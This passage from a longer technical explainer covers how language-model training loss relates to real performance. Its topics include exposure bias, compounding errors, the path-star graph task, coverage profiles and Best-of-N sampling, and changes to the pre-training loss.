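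He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* that the loss is lowest when the distribution from which the model samples matches human text, so the loss does not favour such a mismatch. Exposure bias can therefore do harm only because real models do not reach this minimum.

To measure the harm, He and colleagues trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles and gave it either human prefixes or prefixes it had generated. They compared the next 20 tokens. If errors accumulate, the advantage of human prefixes should grow with the length of the prefix.

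The gap between continuations of human prefixes and continuations of the model's own prefixes did not grow noticeably as the prefixes lengthened from 20 to 60 tokens. Automatic quality scores were at most about 1% better with human prefixes, and tests with 80 and 100 tokens gave similar results. On a scale from 0 to 5, human raters gave the continuations an average quality of 3.74 after 20-token human prefixes and 3.72 after the model's own. At 60 tokens, the averages were 3.61 and 3.59. Ratings of how well the continuation fitted its context differed by about 3%, again without a clear trend.

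The model could recover from a corrupted prefix. When He and colleagues shuffled all the words in a human-written prefix, the quality score of the next 20 tokens was 6–10% worse, but the difference shrank as the model wrote more text. They concluded that this ability to recover may prevent errors from building up.

These findings need not conflict with the rising entropy in longer passages. If a model has a 1-in-5,000 chance of derailing at each token and never recovers, 1.2% of its passages will have derailed after 60 tokens and 18.5% after 1,024. The increase from 20 to 60 tokens would be less than one percentage point, which He and colleagues could easily have missed. Their models were also small, and recovering a fluent style after scrambled words is probably easier than noticing that an earlier statement was false.

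### Success over many steps

A common argument treats the accumulation of errors as a basic limit on language models. If each step goes wrong with probability e, a task of n steps succeeds with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each step has a 1% chance of error, a 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time and a 1,000-step task only 0.004% of the time. This calculation assumes that the chance of an error is the same at every step, regardless of earlier errors, and that a single error permanently ruins the task.

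The 2026 paper *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* explicitly states the assumption that a model cannot roll back an early error by itself. A model that only adds tokens cannot delete what it has written, but it can write that an earlier step was wrong and continue from a corrected version, so the final answer may still be right.

Even unreliable error correction makes a long solution much more likely to end up correct. Suppose a correct solution has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, and a wrong one has a 5% chance of being corrected at each later step. After 100 steps, the solution is correct about 83% of the time, compared with 37% without correction, and further steps barely lower the 83%. With a 20% chance of correction, it is correct about 95% of the time.

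Many errors also need no repair. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) separates the error a model makes at one step from drift, the additional harm from earlier errors. In its analysis, drift begins only when the meaning of the text so far makes the correct output unreachable. An awkward word would not cause drift, but a wrong assumption about the question might. The success rate can still fall exponentially, but e is then the rate of unrecoverable errors, which may be far lower than the rate of all errors.

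In Karan and Du's best result on MATH500, the model solved 74.8% of the problems, with solutions averaging 679 tokens. If every token had the same independent chance of ruining a solution, that chance would be about 1 in 2,300. The model may make fatal errors this rarely, or it may make more errors and repair some of them, and its accuracy alone doesn't show which.

Whether an error persists also depends on how a system uses its earlier output. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested models that predict how a situation described in text will develop. In one experiment, the researchers inserted a false fact into the predicted situation. The false fact kept affecting the results when each prediction became the input for the next. Its effect faded when the model instead reasoned through the intermediate steps in a structured way, without using its earlier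 predictions as input.

Agents, systems that use a language model to carry out tasks over many actions, often reuse their earlier output. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how an error, such as a missing filter in a database query or a wrong diagnosis, can remain in an agent's working files, where the agent treats it as correct in later steps. The final result can then be internally consistent but wrong. As tasks get longer, agents increasingly make local fixes instead of rechecking their original assumptions.

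*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, concludes that independent errors are a useful starting assumption but not a confirmed law. The evidence it reviews suggests instead that a run either goes well or fails completely. Researchers cannot yet reliably predict which will happen. A constant risk of derailment would also produce both outcomes, so this pattern alone does not refute the formula. A risk that varies between tasks or falls as a run continues would refute it.

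Suppose half of all tasks carry no risk for an agent, and the other half carry a 2% chance of a fatal error at each step. The average risk at the first step is 1%, as before. But the agent completes 57% of the tasks that take 100 steps and 50% of those that take 1,000, whereas the formula predicts 37% and 0.004%. Predicting success on long tasks from the error rate on short ones therefore also requires knowing how the risk is distributed and how often the agent repairs its mistakes.

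## Finding a path in a graph: low loss with a wrong answer

The formula (1 − e)ⁿ assumes that a model predicts each token well as long as the text before it is correct, and does badly only when it has to continue from its own mistakes. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a task on which the model never learns to predict one crucial token, even after a correct prefix. It predicts all the other tokens correctly, so its average loss is low, but it finds the answer no more often than it would by guessing.

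### The task

A path-star graph has a central node and several arms, each a chain of nodes leading away from the centre. The model reads a list of the connections between nodes (the edges), followed by the centre and the end of one arm. It then has to write the path from the centre to that end. The nodes are random numbers from 0 to 99, so a number gives no clue about which arm it belongs to. Each edge names the node nearer the centre first, and the edges come in random order. With two arms and a path of four nodes, an example could look like this:

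Input: 8 63 | 17 5 | 90 31 | 42 8 | 17 42 | 5 90 / 17 63 =

Output: 17 42 8 63

The numbers after the slash mean that the task is to find the path from 17 to 63. The first step from 17 could be to 5 or 42, and the easiest way to choose is to work backwards from 63. The only edge into 63 comes from 8, and the only edge into 8 comes from 42, which is next to the centre.

### How the revealed path teaches copying

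Under teacher forcing, the model sees "17 42" when it predicts the third node, even if it would have chosen 5 instead of 42. To predict 8, it only has to find the edge that starts with 42 and copy the other number. It can then find 63 the same way, from the edge that starts with 8. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

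Transformers learn this kind of copying easily. Once a model does it reliably, the loss on the copied nodes and its gradient are close to zero, so these nodes contribute almost nothing to further training. Only the first step away from the centre still has a substantial loss. To predict that step correctly, the model must do several backward lookups in a row, and one wrong lookup usually makes the result as bad as if all were wrong.

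Suppose the solution takes four operations, and the model could use any of ten candidates for each. Only one of the 10,000 combinations works, and a combination that is only partly right doesn't lower the loss on the first step. With separate feedback on each operation, 40 trials would be enough. Bachmann and Nagarajan use this reasoning to argue that the time needed to learn from the first step alone grows exponentially with the number of operations. They acknowledge an exception that could apply to their own task, where every operation is the same lookup. A learner inclined to repeat one operation would have only ten candidates to try.

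### What the average over tokens hides

Suppose a graph has five arms, the correct path has five nodes, and a model guesses the first step from the centre and copies the rest. The first token is the centre, which the question states, so its loss is zero. The second token has a loss of ln 5 = 1.609 nats and the other three have zero loss, so the average is 0.32 nats per token. Under teacher forcing, the model predicts 4.2 of the five tokens correctly on average, or 84%. When it generates a path itself, it picks the right arm 20% of the time and otherwise follows a wrong arm to its end.

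| Nodes in the path | Loss per token (nats) | Tokens predicted correctly | Paths found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.322 | 84% | 20% |
| 20 | 0.080 | 96% | 20% |
| 100 | 0.016 | 99.2% | 20% |

Both averages improve as the paths get longer, but the model doesn't find the correct path any more often. The total loss is more informative because it stays at 1.609 nats in every row, which corresponds to a probability of e^−1.609 = 0.2 for the whole correct path.

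Even the total does not show how the loss is spread across the tokens. Suppose another model gives each of the five correct tokens a probability of 0.725. Its loss is also 0.322 nats per token, and sampling from it also gives the right path 20% of the time. But the correct token is always the most probable one, so greedy choice would find the right path every time. With the guessing model, greedy choice would still find it only 20% of the time.

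### Results for three models

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 examples of each graph shape and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. GPT-Mini, a small transformer, and Mamba, a recurrent network, started from random parameters. GPT-2 Large had already been pre-trained on ordinary text.

The researchers also trained models in two other ways. In one, the model wrote the path in reverse, from the end of the arm to the centre. In the other, called teacherless training, they replaced the revealed path with identical dummy tokens, so the model had to predict every node from the graph and the question alone. The table gives the percentage of new graphs for which each model found the whole path. The last row is for a GPT-2 Large that learned to predict only the first step.

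| Model and training | 2 arms, 5 nodes | 2 arms, 20 nodes | 5 arms, 5 nodes | 10 arms, 5 nodes | 20 arms, 5 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the arm | 50 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| GPT-Mini, standard | 49.8 | 49.1 | 19.1 | 8.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 Large, standard | 48.9 | 49.2 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Mamba, standard | 48.5 | 48.7 | 20.2 | 9.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-Mini, reversed | 99.7 | 99.8 | 100 | 99.8 | 0.0 |
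| GPT-2 Large, reversed | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Mamba, reversed | 98.5 | 96.2 | 99.1 | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-Mini, teacherless | 99.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 Large, teacherless | 99.9 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
| Mamba, teacherless | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 Large, first step only | 50.2 | 50.4 | 18.9 | 10.4 | 4.5 |

With standard training, no model did better than guessing. To check for the shortcut, the researchers gave the models a randomly chosen neighbour of the centre as the first step. On graphs with up to ten arms, the models followed the arm from that neighbour to its end in 96–100% of cases, whether or not it was the right one. GPT-Mini rarely went wrong after a correct first step, even on paths of 40 nodes, so errors building up during generation did not cause the failure.

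Reversing the path makes the task easy because each step then takes a single lookup. Teacherless training removes the shortcut, but the remaining task is often so hard that the models could not fit the training examples. Where GPT-2 Large succeeded, it learned the nodes near the end of the arm before the earlier ones, as expected if it was learning to search backwards.

The model in the last row had nothing to copy and was still no better than chance, so copying does not interfere directly with learning the first step. That step is hard to learn from its own loss alone, and copying removes the help that could have come from the other nodes.

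### Changes to the data

A transformer can in principle carry out the backward search. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) proved this by writing the search in RASP, a programming language whose programs correspond to transformers. A model that reads from left to right can pass information only forwards, so its program is complicated and needs different rules depending on which of two connected edges comes first in the list.

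When Frydenlund kept the edges of each arm together and put the question before the graph, a small transformer learned the task in all 11 runs for each number of arms from two to five. With shuffled edges, every run failed. But Frydenlund (2025) points out in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* that the orderly layout allows another shortcut, because the first step is always a fixed number of positions before the end of the arm.

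The 2025 experiments kept the edges shuffled and generated new examples throughout training, so that models could not memorise them. The original task remained unlearnable even with only nine nodes in the graph. Several changes made small graphs learnable:

- hiding or replacing some nodes of the revealed path;
- asking for a random node on the arm instead of always its end;
- mixing paths of different lengths;
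- training on branching trees and testing on ordinary arms.

Asking for a random node shows why such changes help. If the question names the second node after the centre, the model needs only one backward lookup to find the first step, and if it names the third, two. The model can therefore learn the search in stages. Copying still works for the later nodes, so the shortcut alone cannot explain the failure. Frydenlund argues that models fail the original task because it lacks these partial problems.

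None of the methods scaled to graphs with many or long arms. Asking for a random node worked in only 3 of 20 runs when the setup was closer to Bachmann and Nagarajan's, with a fixed set of examples and the question after the graph.

Another experiment suggests that choosing an arm is not the main difficulty. Before answering, the model had to list the first and last nodes of each arm. It could identify the first entry in the list but usually failed to find the node at the other end of that arm, even though this required no choice between arms. Only 4 of 80 runs succeeded at the whole task.

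Models learned easily when the training answers wrote the arm backwards before giving the path. When the models could list the arm's nodes in any order, they did not discover that backwards was the easy order. Written reasoning can remove the problem, but in these experiments the training text had to show the model which reasoning to write.

### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction changes the loss instead of the data. At each position i, the model predicts the next k tokens, and the loss is

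L = −Σᵢ Σⱼ log Qⱼ(xᵢ₊ⱼ | x₁, …, xᵢ), with j running from 1 to k

With k = 4 on a five-node path, a model at the centre must predict all four remaining nodes before seeing any of them. The fourth is the end node, which is given in the question. Finding the third takes one backward lookup, the second takes two and the first takes three, so the loss rewards each stage of the search.

*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that training a model to predict two tokens at once is enough on graphs with two arms and three-node paths, where next-token training fails. The model learned to work backwards from the end, and similar attention patterns appeared in a larger transformer on five-arm graphs. The failure of next-token training on three-node paths is surprising because Bachmann and Nagarajan expected these paths, which need only one backward lookup, to be easy.

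Results on five-arm graphs with a path length of five also conflict. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), multi-token prediction failed on these graphs even with four prediction heads. Only the paper's own method, which trains a model to predict the order of upcoming tokens, reached perfect accuracy. Frydenlund likewise had more success ranking future nodes than giving each a fixed weight in the loss. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a model to predict its own next internal state and reports close to 100% accuracy on every graph shape tested. It also reports that losses for predicting additional tokens made models considerably worse at predicting the next one.

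Teacherless training has another drawback in ordinary text, where many answers may be acceptable. If a sentence is equally likely to end in "New York" or "Los Angeles", a model that predicts the two words independently will write "New Angeles" a quarter of the time. The path task does not have this problem because the question determines the whole answer.

Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, extended the argument to tasks with many good answers. Their artificial tasks require a model to find new connections in a network of facts, as in wordplay, or to construct new patterns, as in designing mathematics problems. They report that models trained on next-token prediction memorised too much, while models trained with a teacherless method and diffusion models, which do not have to generate tokens from left to right, produced more varied and original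 answers. Adding random noise to the input created variety about as well as raising the temperature, and sometimes better.

### The minimum is correct but hard to reach

A model that always finds the right arm has a loss of zero, so the cross-entropy loss strongly favours the correct solution over guessing. The difference is 1.609 nats per path in the five-arm case, compared with about 0.001 nats per sentence for removing the empty translations discussed earlier. However, gradient descent moves in small steps, and no small step from the guessing solution seems to lead towards the search.

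Reversing the path supports this reading. The minimum loss is zero in both directions, so the order of the nodes affects only how easily a model learns the solution.

The two sets of models reached the same score in different ways, however. Except on the hardest graphs, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained their models until they got every training example right. These models minimised their training loss by memorising first steps, and failed on new graphs. On new graphs, such a model can have a much higher loss than one that guesses evenly. If it gives one random arm a probability of 0.9 and the other four 0.025 each, its average loss on the first step is 2.97 nats. Frydenlund's models saw new graphs throughout training, so they could not memorise them. When they failed, they spread their probability evenly over the possible first steps, which gives the 1.609 nats calculated above. Their failure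 is the clearer case of an optimisation problem, because the correct solution would have lowered their training loss.

The choice of loss still matters. The teacherless loss also has a minimum of zero on this task, but its gradients away from the minimum are different. With teacherless training, GPT-2 Large learned the task on several graphs where it failed with standard training.

### Stories and other text

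Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same failure affects fiction. Suppose a hero's friend betrays him, and the story later reveals that the friend was a double agent. A writer has to plan this before the betrayal. During training, a model can predict the revelation from the earlier events in the story, so it may never learn to plan for it. It may then write arbitrary conflicts with forced resolutions. The researchers did not test this, and say it is unclear whether the failure occurs in ordinary text generation. Frydenlund, who did not test stories either, doubts that the failure would be nearly as strong in complex tasks, because small changes were enough to make the path task learnable.

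More recent work shows that next-token training can prepare a model for later tokens. When a transformer predicts a token, it uses its internal states at earlier positions, so the gradient from that token also changes how the model computes those states. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) blocked this part of the gradient in small transformers trained on children's stories. This raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29. The models still represented parts of speech and simple grammar about as well as normally trained ones, so the blocked signal seems to matter more for other properties of a story.

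In the path task, the loss on later nodes can also train the model's computation at earlier positions, but copying brings that loss close to zero, so it provides almost no training signal. Later words in a story are rarely that predictable, which may be why this problem affects training on prose less. The experiment used stories written by GPT-4 and did not test for the shortcut itself.

Rofin and colleagues also examined Gemma 2, a larger language model from Google. The internal features most useful for predicting tokens up to five places ahead tended to be those that mainly affected the next token. Much of what looks like planning in the model may therefore be information it uses to predict the next token.

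In *Soft Teacher Forcing*, Fahes, Schmid and Arnab (2026) fine-tuned models on mathematics solutions and made the revealed text less exact by blending each token with the model's own predictions for that position. This improved accuracy on GSM8K for all seven models they tried, including a rise from 44.7% to 49.3% for Gemma2-2B. The gain is consistent with models relying too heavily on the revealed text, but the blending may also help by adding variety to the training data.

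## Best-of-N sampling: why equal loss does not mean equal performance

The models trained on path-star graphs had a low average loss but found the right path no more often than they would have by guessing. Ordinary language models rarely fail so completely, and a lower loss has usually come with better results on tests. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, measured how closely loss and test results are related.

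Researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and gave the copies 12 tests, from trivia to mathematics problems. When they plotted scores against training loss, the copies of all three models fell on the same curve. A small model trained for a long time therefore scored about as well as a large model trained briefly to the same loss. On TriviaQA, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and separate training runs of different lengths, followed the same pattern.

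On four of the tests (two sets of exam questions, and the GSM8K mathematics problems in English and Chinese), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose. On the exam questions, Du and colleagues found the same threshold when they measured the probability of the correct option instead of accuracy, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain it. Nobody could have predicted the rise from the scores of models with a loss above 2.2.

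All these models had the same corpus, vocabulary and type of network. Losses per token are not comparable between models with different vocabularies. If one model splits a text into 100 tokens and another into 125, and both give the text the same probability, the first model's loss per token is 25% higher. Even when all three factors are the same, equal training loss does not mathematically guarantee equal performance, because the probability of a correct answer depends on the loss on that answer, while the training loss is an average over all documents, few of which resemble a test question.

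### Equal loss, different results after further training

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) found models with the same loss that performed differently. They generated artificial training text from random grammars, simple models with hidden states and an existing language model, so they could calculate the text's entropy and see when a model had practically reached the minimum loss. The models learned to predict a hidden token from the words on both sides, using the same cross-entropy loss that other models use to predict the next token.

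The researchers then either trained each model further on a new task, such as identifying part of a sentence's grammatical structure, or trained a linear probe on its internal representations. Performance on these tasks kept improving with more pre-training after the loss had stopped falling. Larger models did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss. Standard training also gave better results than a procedure designed to harm later performance without raising the loss.

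At the minimum loss, all these models give nearly the same probabilities, so the differences must lie in their internal representations, which later training uses but the loss does not measure. Liu and colleagues found that the better models were in flatter regions, where small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss, and proved that gradient descent on random batches of data favours such regions. They note that training on real text rarely gets this close to the minimum, so the effect may be different for models trained on it.

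Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, cite two other 2025 papers as evidence that the loss can fail to predict performance, or even improve while performance gets worse. One is *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, by Lourie, Hu and Cho. The other is *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, by Springer and colleagues, which describes how a model becomes harder to adapt when developers keep lowering its loss by training it on ever more text. Chen and colleagues propose an explanation based only on a model's output probabilities, in which performance depends on both the average loss and how the loss is spread over different responses.

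### Many attempts at the same problem

Best-of-N sampling draws N responses to a prompt, scores each one and keeps the best. It needs an outside check, such as tests for a computer program, whereas power sampling relies on the model's own probabilities. If the check reliably separates right from wrong, Best-of-N succeeds whenever at least one of the N responses is correct. Pass@N is the probability that at least one is correct.

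Suppose every prompt has one correct response, which always follows the prompt in the data. An even model gives the correct response a probability of 0.1 on every prompt. An uneven model gives it a probability of 1 on 75% of prompts and 0.0001 on the other 25%. Both have an average loss of 2.303 nats per response.

| Attempts | Even model solves | Uneven model solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 75% |
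| 10 | 65% | 75% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 75.1% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 90.8% |

The uneven model solves far more prompts than the even model with one attempt, but far fewer with 50. If it gave the correct response a probability of 1 on 80% of prompts, its loss would fall to 1.842 nats, well below the even model's, but it would still solve only 80.1% of prompts with 50 attempts.

The coverage profile captures this difference. With a prompt x and a response y drawn from the data, it is

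Cov_N = Pr[P(y | x) / Q(y | x) ≥ N]

This is the share of the data's responses that are at least N times less likely under the model than under the data, so a lower value means better coverage. At N = 50, it is 0 for the even model and 0.25 for the uneven one. At N = 5, it is 1 for the even model and still 0.25 for the uneven one, so which model has better coverage depends on the number of attempts.

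KL divergence and the coverage profile both summarize the log ratio ln(P/Q). KL divergence is its mean, and Cov_N is the share of responses for which the log ratio is at least ln N. Two models can have the same mean but very different tails.

Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to succeed. If the number of attempts is proportional to N, the success rate is lower than that of the target responses by Cov_N, up to constant factors. The data can include incorrect responses. For example, if 10% of the data's responses to a prompt are correct and the model fails to cover 1% of all responses at level N/10, the error is at most about 10%, because the uncovered responses could all be correct and so make up a tenth of the correct ones.

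### What the loss guarantees about coverage

A low KL divergence does limit the coverage profile. For N above e, or about 2.72,

Cov_N ≤ KL(P ‖ Q) / ln(N/e)

To see why, let u = P/Q and f(u) = u ln u − u + 1. The average of f(u) over the model's responses is the KL divergence, because the last two terms cancel on average. The function f is never negative, and f(u)/u = ln u − 1 + 1/u increases with u when u is above 1. Responses with u ≥ N therefore contribute at least Cov_N × (ln N − 1 + 1/N) to the KL divergence. Dropping the 1/N term gives the bound.

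For the uneven model at N = 10,000, the bound is 0.28 and the true value is 0.25, so the bound cannot be made much tighter without more information about the model. For the even model at N = 50, the bound is 0.79, although the true value is 0.

The bound becomes useless for long responses. An excess loss of 0.01 nats per token adds up to a KL divergence of 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. The bound is then above 1 for any N below e¹¹ (about 60,000), so it rules nothing out. By Chen and colleagues' rule of thumb, N ≈ exp(KL/error), guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 takes e¹⁰⁰ samples, or about 10⁴³.

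More careful training cannot always prevent this growth with length. Chen and colleagues construct a family of models that produce responses of H tokens and have one adjustable parameter. For any method of choosing a model from this family using n examples, there is a data distribution for which the KL divergence is at least H/(4n) with probability at least 25%. Yet developers get useful results from a modest number of long samples, so the models they train must have better coverage than the bound suggests.

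### Why coverage can be good when KL divergence is infinite

Suppose the response is 1 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise. The model with the highest likelihood copies the frequencies in its training data. With 1,000 examples, there is a 37% chance that no 1 occurs. The model then gives 1 a probability of zero, and the KL divergence is infinite. But the model leaves only 0.1% of responses uncovered, so Cov_N is 0.001 for any N of 2 or more. With many more examples, the model's probability for 1 is very likely to be at least half the true one, and coverage is then perfect for N above 2.

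The uncovered response is part of the missing mass, like a birthday that nobody in the sample has. The coverage profile measures only how often such responses occur, not how much they add to the loss.

The main theorem in "The Coverage Principle" generalises this example. It assumes that the family of available models includes the data distribution P, and that training picks the model with the highest likelihood on n examples. For N ≥ 8, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, Cov_N is then at most a constant times

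(1/ln N) × min over ε of [ln M(ε)/n + ε] + [ln M(c ln N) + ln(1/δ)]/n

Here c is another constant, and M(ε) measures the size of the family. M(ε) is the smallest number of distributions such that every model in the family is within ε of one of them in log-probability, for every prompt and response. The first term depends on fine differences between models and shrinks as N grows. The second term depends only on coarse differences, of about c ln N, so a larger N leaves fewer models to tell apart.

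Response length does not appear in the formula, though it can affect M. For linear models, which apply a softmax to weighted sums of fixed features, length enters only through its logarithm when the model has few parameters. For those with many parameters, a related bound replaces length with a measure of how much the features vary across possible next tokens, so a long response in which most tokens are nearly certain counts as a short one.

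The proof shows that a model with poor coverage cannot have the highest likelihood. Suppose a model fails to cover a share s of responses at level N. About sn of the n training responses are then at least N times less likely under the model than under P, and each adds at least ln N nats to the model's loss compared with P. The model can have a higher likelihood than P only if its lower loss on the other examples more than offsets this increase. Chen and colleagues prove that the possible offset is limited, so s must be small for the model with the highest likelihood. A larger N increases the loss on each uncovered response, so s must be even smaller.

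The argument requires only that the penalty for each uncovered response be at least ln N. The penalty for a long response can easily reach 1,000 nats, which greatly increases the KL divergence but does not weaken the conclusion.

Gradient descent may not find the model with the highest likelihood, as the path-star graphs showed. For linear models, Chen and colleagues prove that a single pass of ordinary gradient descent can give coverage that worsens in proportion to response length. Rescaling each update according to the size of its gradient removes this dependence. They suggest that Adam, a widely used training algorithm that also rescales its updates, may have a similar advantage, but they have not proved it.

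### Graphs on which a lower loss means worse coverage

Chen and colleagues tested these ideas with small transformers that search for paths in graphs. Each graph has eight layers of four nodes between a start and an end. In six of the layers, only one node leads onwards. In the other two, two nodes do, one even-numbered and one odd-numbered, so each graph has four valid paths. In 90% of the data, a rule picks the even-numbered node in even-numbered layers and the odd-numbered node in odd-numbered layers. In the other 10%, the rule is reversed. Which rule applies can be calculated from half of the graph's nodes, but the calculation is too hard for the model to learn during fine-tuning.

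The researchers first trained a model on an equal mixture of three kinds of graph, one for each rule and a third with a random path. They then fine-tuned it on the 90/10 mixture. Coverage was best partway through fine-tuning, when the model did equally well under both rules. After that, the loss kept falling while coverage got worse. For small N, KL divergence and coverage predicted Pass@N about equally well, but for large N coverage predicted it better.

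A simplified version of the task shows why. Suppose a model has learned to avoid dead ends and always produces one of the two paths the rules would pick, but has not learned to identify which rule applies.

| Probability of common / rare rule's path | Loss (nats per path) | Cov₅ | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 50% | 99.6% |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.1 | 82% | 95.7% |

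The loss is lowest when the model matches the 90/10 split, which is also better for a single attempt. With eight attempts, the even split is better because it makes the rare rule's path more likely to turn up in at least one of them.

This result does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that the family includes a model that matches the data. Here such a model was not attainable in practice, and lowering the average loss meant losing coverage of the rarer graphs. The result comes from fine-tuning on a skewed mixture, so it does not establish whether coverage also gets worse late in the pre-training of large language models.

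A second experiment varied the length of the paths by using graphs with 8, 16 and 24 layers. Only one path was valid in 94% of the graphs, and the model learned these quickly, but most of the other graphs required a rule that it could not learn. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to the number of layers, while the coverage profile stayed the same. Guessing at every fork in the hard graphs would produce this result. Longer paths have more forks, so each failure would add more to the KL divergence, but the model would still fail on the same share of graphs.

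### Choosing a checkpoint by tournament

Developers usually save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and continue with the one with the lowest loss on held-out text. They cannot choose by coverage directly, because the coverage profile depends on the unknown probabilities P. Chen and colleagues propose a tournament that uses the other checkpoints in place of P. It compares each checkpoint with every other one by computing the share of held-out responses to which the other assigns at least N times as much probability. A checkpoint's score is the largest of these shares, and the tournament selects the checkpoint with the lowest score.

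The even and uneven models have equal loss, but which one wins a tournament depends on N. The model with the lower score wins. At N = 50, the even model scores 0 because the uneven model never gives a response 50 times as much probability as the even model does. The uneven model scores 0.25 and loses, because the even model gives the correct response 1,000 times as much probability on a quarter of the prompts. At N = 5, the even model scores 0.75 and the uneven model scores 0.25, so the uneven model wins.

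The tournament has a loose guarantee even when no candidate matches the data. With N = 100, for example, the share of responses that the winner fails to cover at level 1,000 is at most a constant times the sum of three terms: the lowest share that any candidate fails to cover at level 10, an allowance of 0.1 for other candidates that are far from the data, and a sampling error that shrinks with more examples. A more complicated version removes the allowance by also drawing samples from the models, but it works only if some candidate's log-probabilities are all fairly close to those of the data. In the graph experiment, the simple tournament picked checkpoints with higher Pass@N than the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence.

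### What the theory assumes

The most important assumption is that good responses occur in the data. If no text in the corpus solves a kind of problem, a model can cover the corpus perfectly and still fail at that kind of problem no matter how many attempts it gets. The theory also assumes that prompts come from the same distribution in training and in use. It treats the corpus as pairs of prompts and responses, which fits fine-tuning better than pre-training on ordinary documents.

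Requiring coverage of whole responses can also be too strict, because a model may rarely produce the exact reasoning found in the data but often reach the same answer through different reasoning. For tasks in which only the answer counts, Chen and colleagues define a version of the profile that compares the probabilities of final answers.

Coverage also cannot explain the differences that Liu and colleagues found. Models that have reached the minimum loss all give the same probabilities as the data, so they all have perfect coverage. Chen and colleagues leave it to future research to develop a form of coverage that takes internal representations into account.

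Coverage is less certainly linked to success in reinforcement learning than in Best-of-N. A model cannot learn from a correct response that it never produces, and Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which reinforcement learning failed for lack of coverage. They add that nobody yet knows the minimum coverage that reinforcement learning needs.

### Changing the loss with later training in view

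A developer who plans to draw many samples may want to change the loss. Chen and colleagues call *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025), by Feng Chen, Raventós and others, the closest earlier work. It found that a lower cross-entropy loss does not necessarily improve Pass@N, and that Pass@N can fall as training continues. Its remedy, according to its subtitle, is to limit the model's confidence.

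The arithmetic of repeated attempts shows why this can help. If a model solves a problem with probability p, it succeeds at least once in N attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. If training minimised the negative logarithm of this probability instead of −ln p, then with N = 100 the gradient would be 58% of the ordinary one at p = 0.01 but only 0.03% at p = 0.1. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.9 adds almost nothing to the chance of success in 100 attempts, so training would concentrate on problems that the model rarely solves. Cross-entropy keeps rewarding higher confidence on every problem until p reaches 1.

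Wu and colleagues tested changes to the pre-training loss and came out in favour of more confidence. They replaced the reward of 1/q that cross-entropy in effect gives the observed token, where q is the token's current probability, with

(1/q)^((1 − q)^β)

With β = 0, this is ordinary cross-entropy. At q = 0.5, the reward is 2 with β = 0, 2.28 with β = −0.25 and 1.63 with β = 0.5. Another variant keeps the ordinary cross-entropy reward and adds a penalty of 0.1 for every token outside the model's 100 most probable ones.

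They trained a 4-billion-parameter model and two mixture-of-experts models of 10 and 20 billion parameters, which use only some of their parameters for each token. They trained each model on 600 billion tokens, then ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The perplexities at the end of pre-training were similar for all settings, but β = −0.25 gave more concentrated distributions and β = 0.5 gave flatter ones. The table gives averages over six mathematics tests after reinforcement learning.

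| Model and measure | Cross-entropy | β = −0.25 | β = 0.5 | Penalty on improbable tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, one attempt | 20.5% | 21.3% | 21.4% | 21.3% |
| 4 billion, Pass@64 | 51.0% | 50.4% | 50.1% | 51.2% |
| 10 billion, one attempt | 14.4% | 16.2% | 14.5% | 16.5% |
| 10 billion, Pass@64 | 47.5% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 49.9% |
| 20 billion, one attempt | 34.8% | 36.1% | 32.4% | 36.0% |
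| 20 billion, Pass@64 | 65.6% | 67.5% | 68.0% | 67.6% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that a more concentrated distribution is a better starting point for reinforcement learning. Results from the two larger models support this for single attempts, but for the smallest model, β = −0.25 and β = 0.5 ended with the same accuracy. In the 20-billion-parameter model, β = 0.5 gave the lowest accuracy with one attempt and the highest with 64, much like the even model in the earlier example. Most of the differences are one or two percentage points, so some may reflect ordinary variation between training runs.

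With β = 0.5, the distribution started flatter, but its entropy dropped sharply early in reinforcement learning, and the responses became much shorter. Making the base model's distribution flatter therefore does not guarantee variety after reinforcement learning.

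## GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning: what later training does to calibration

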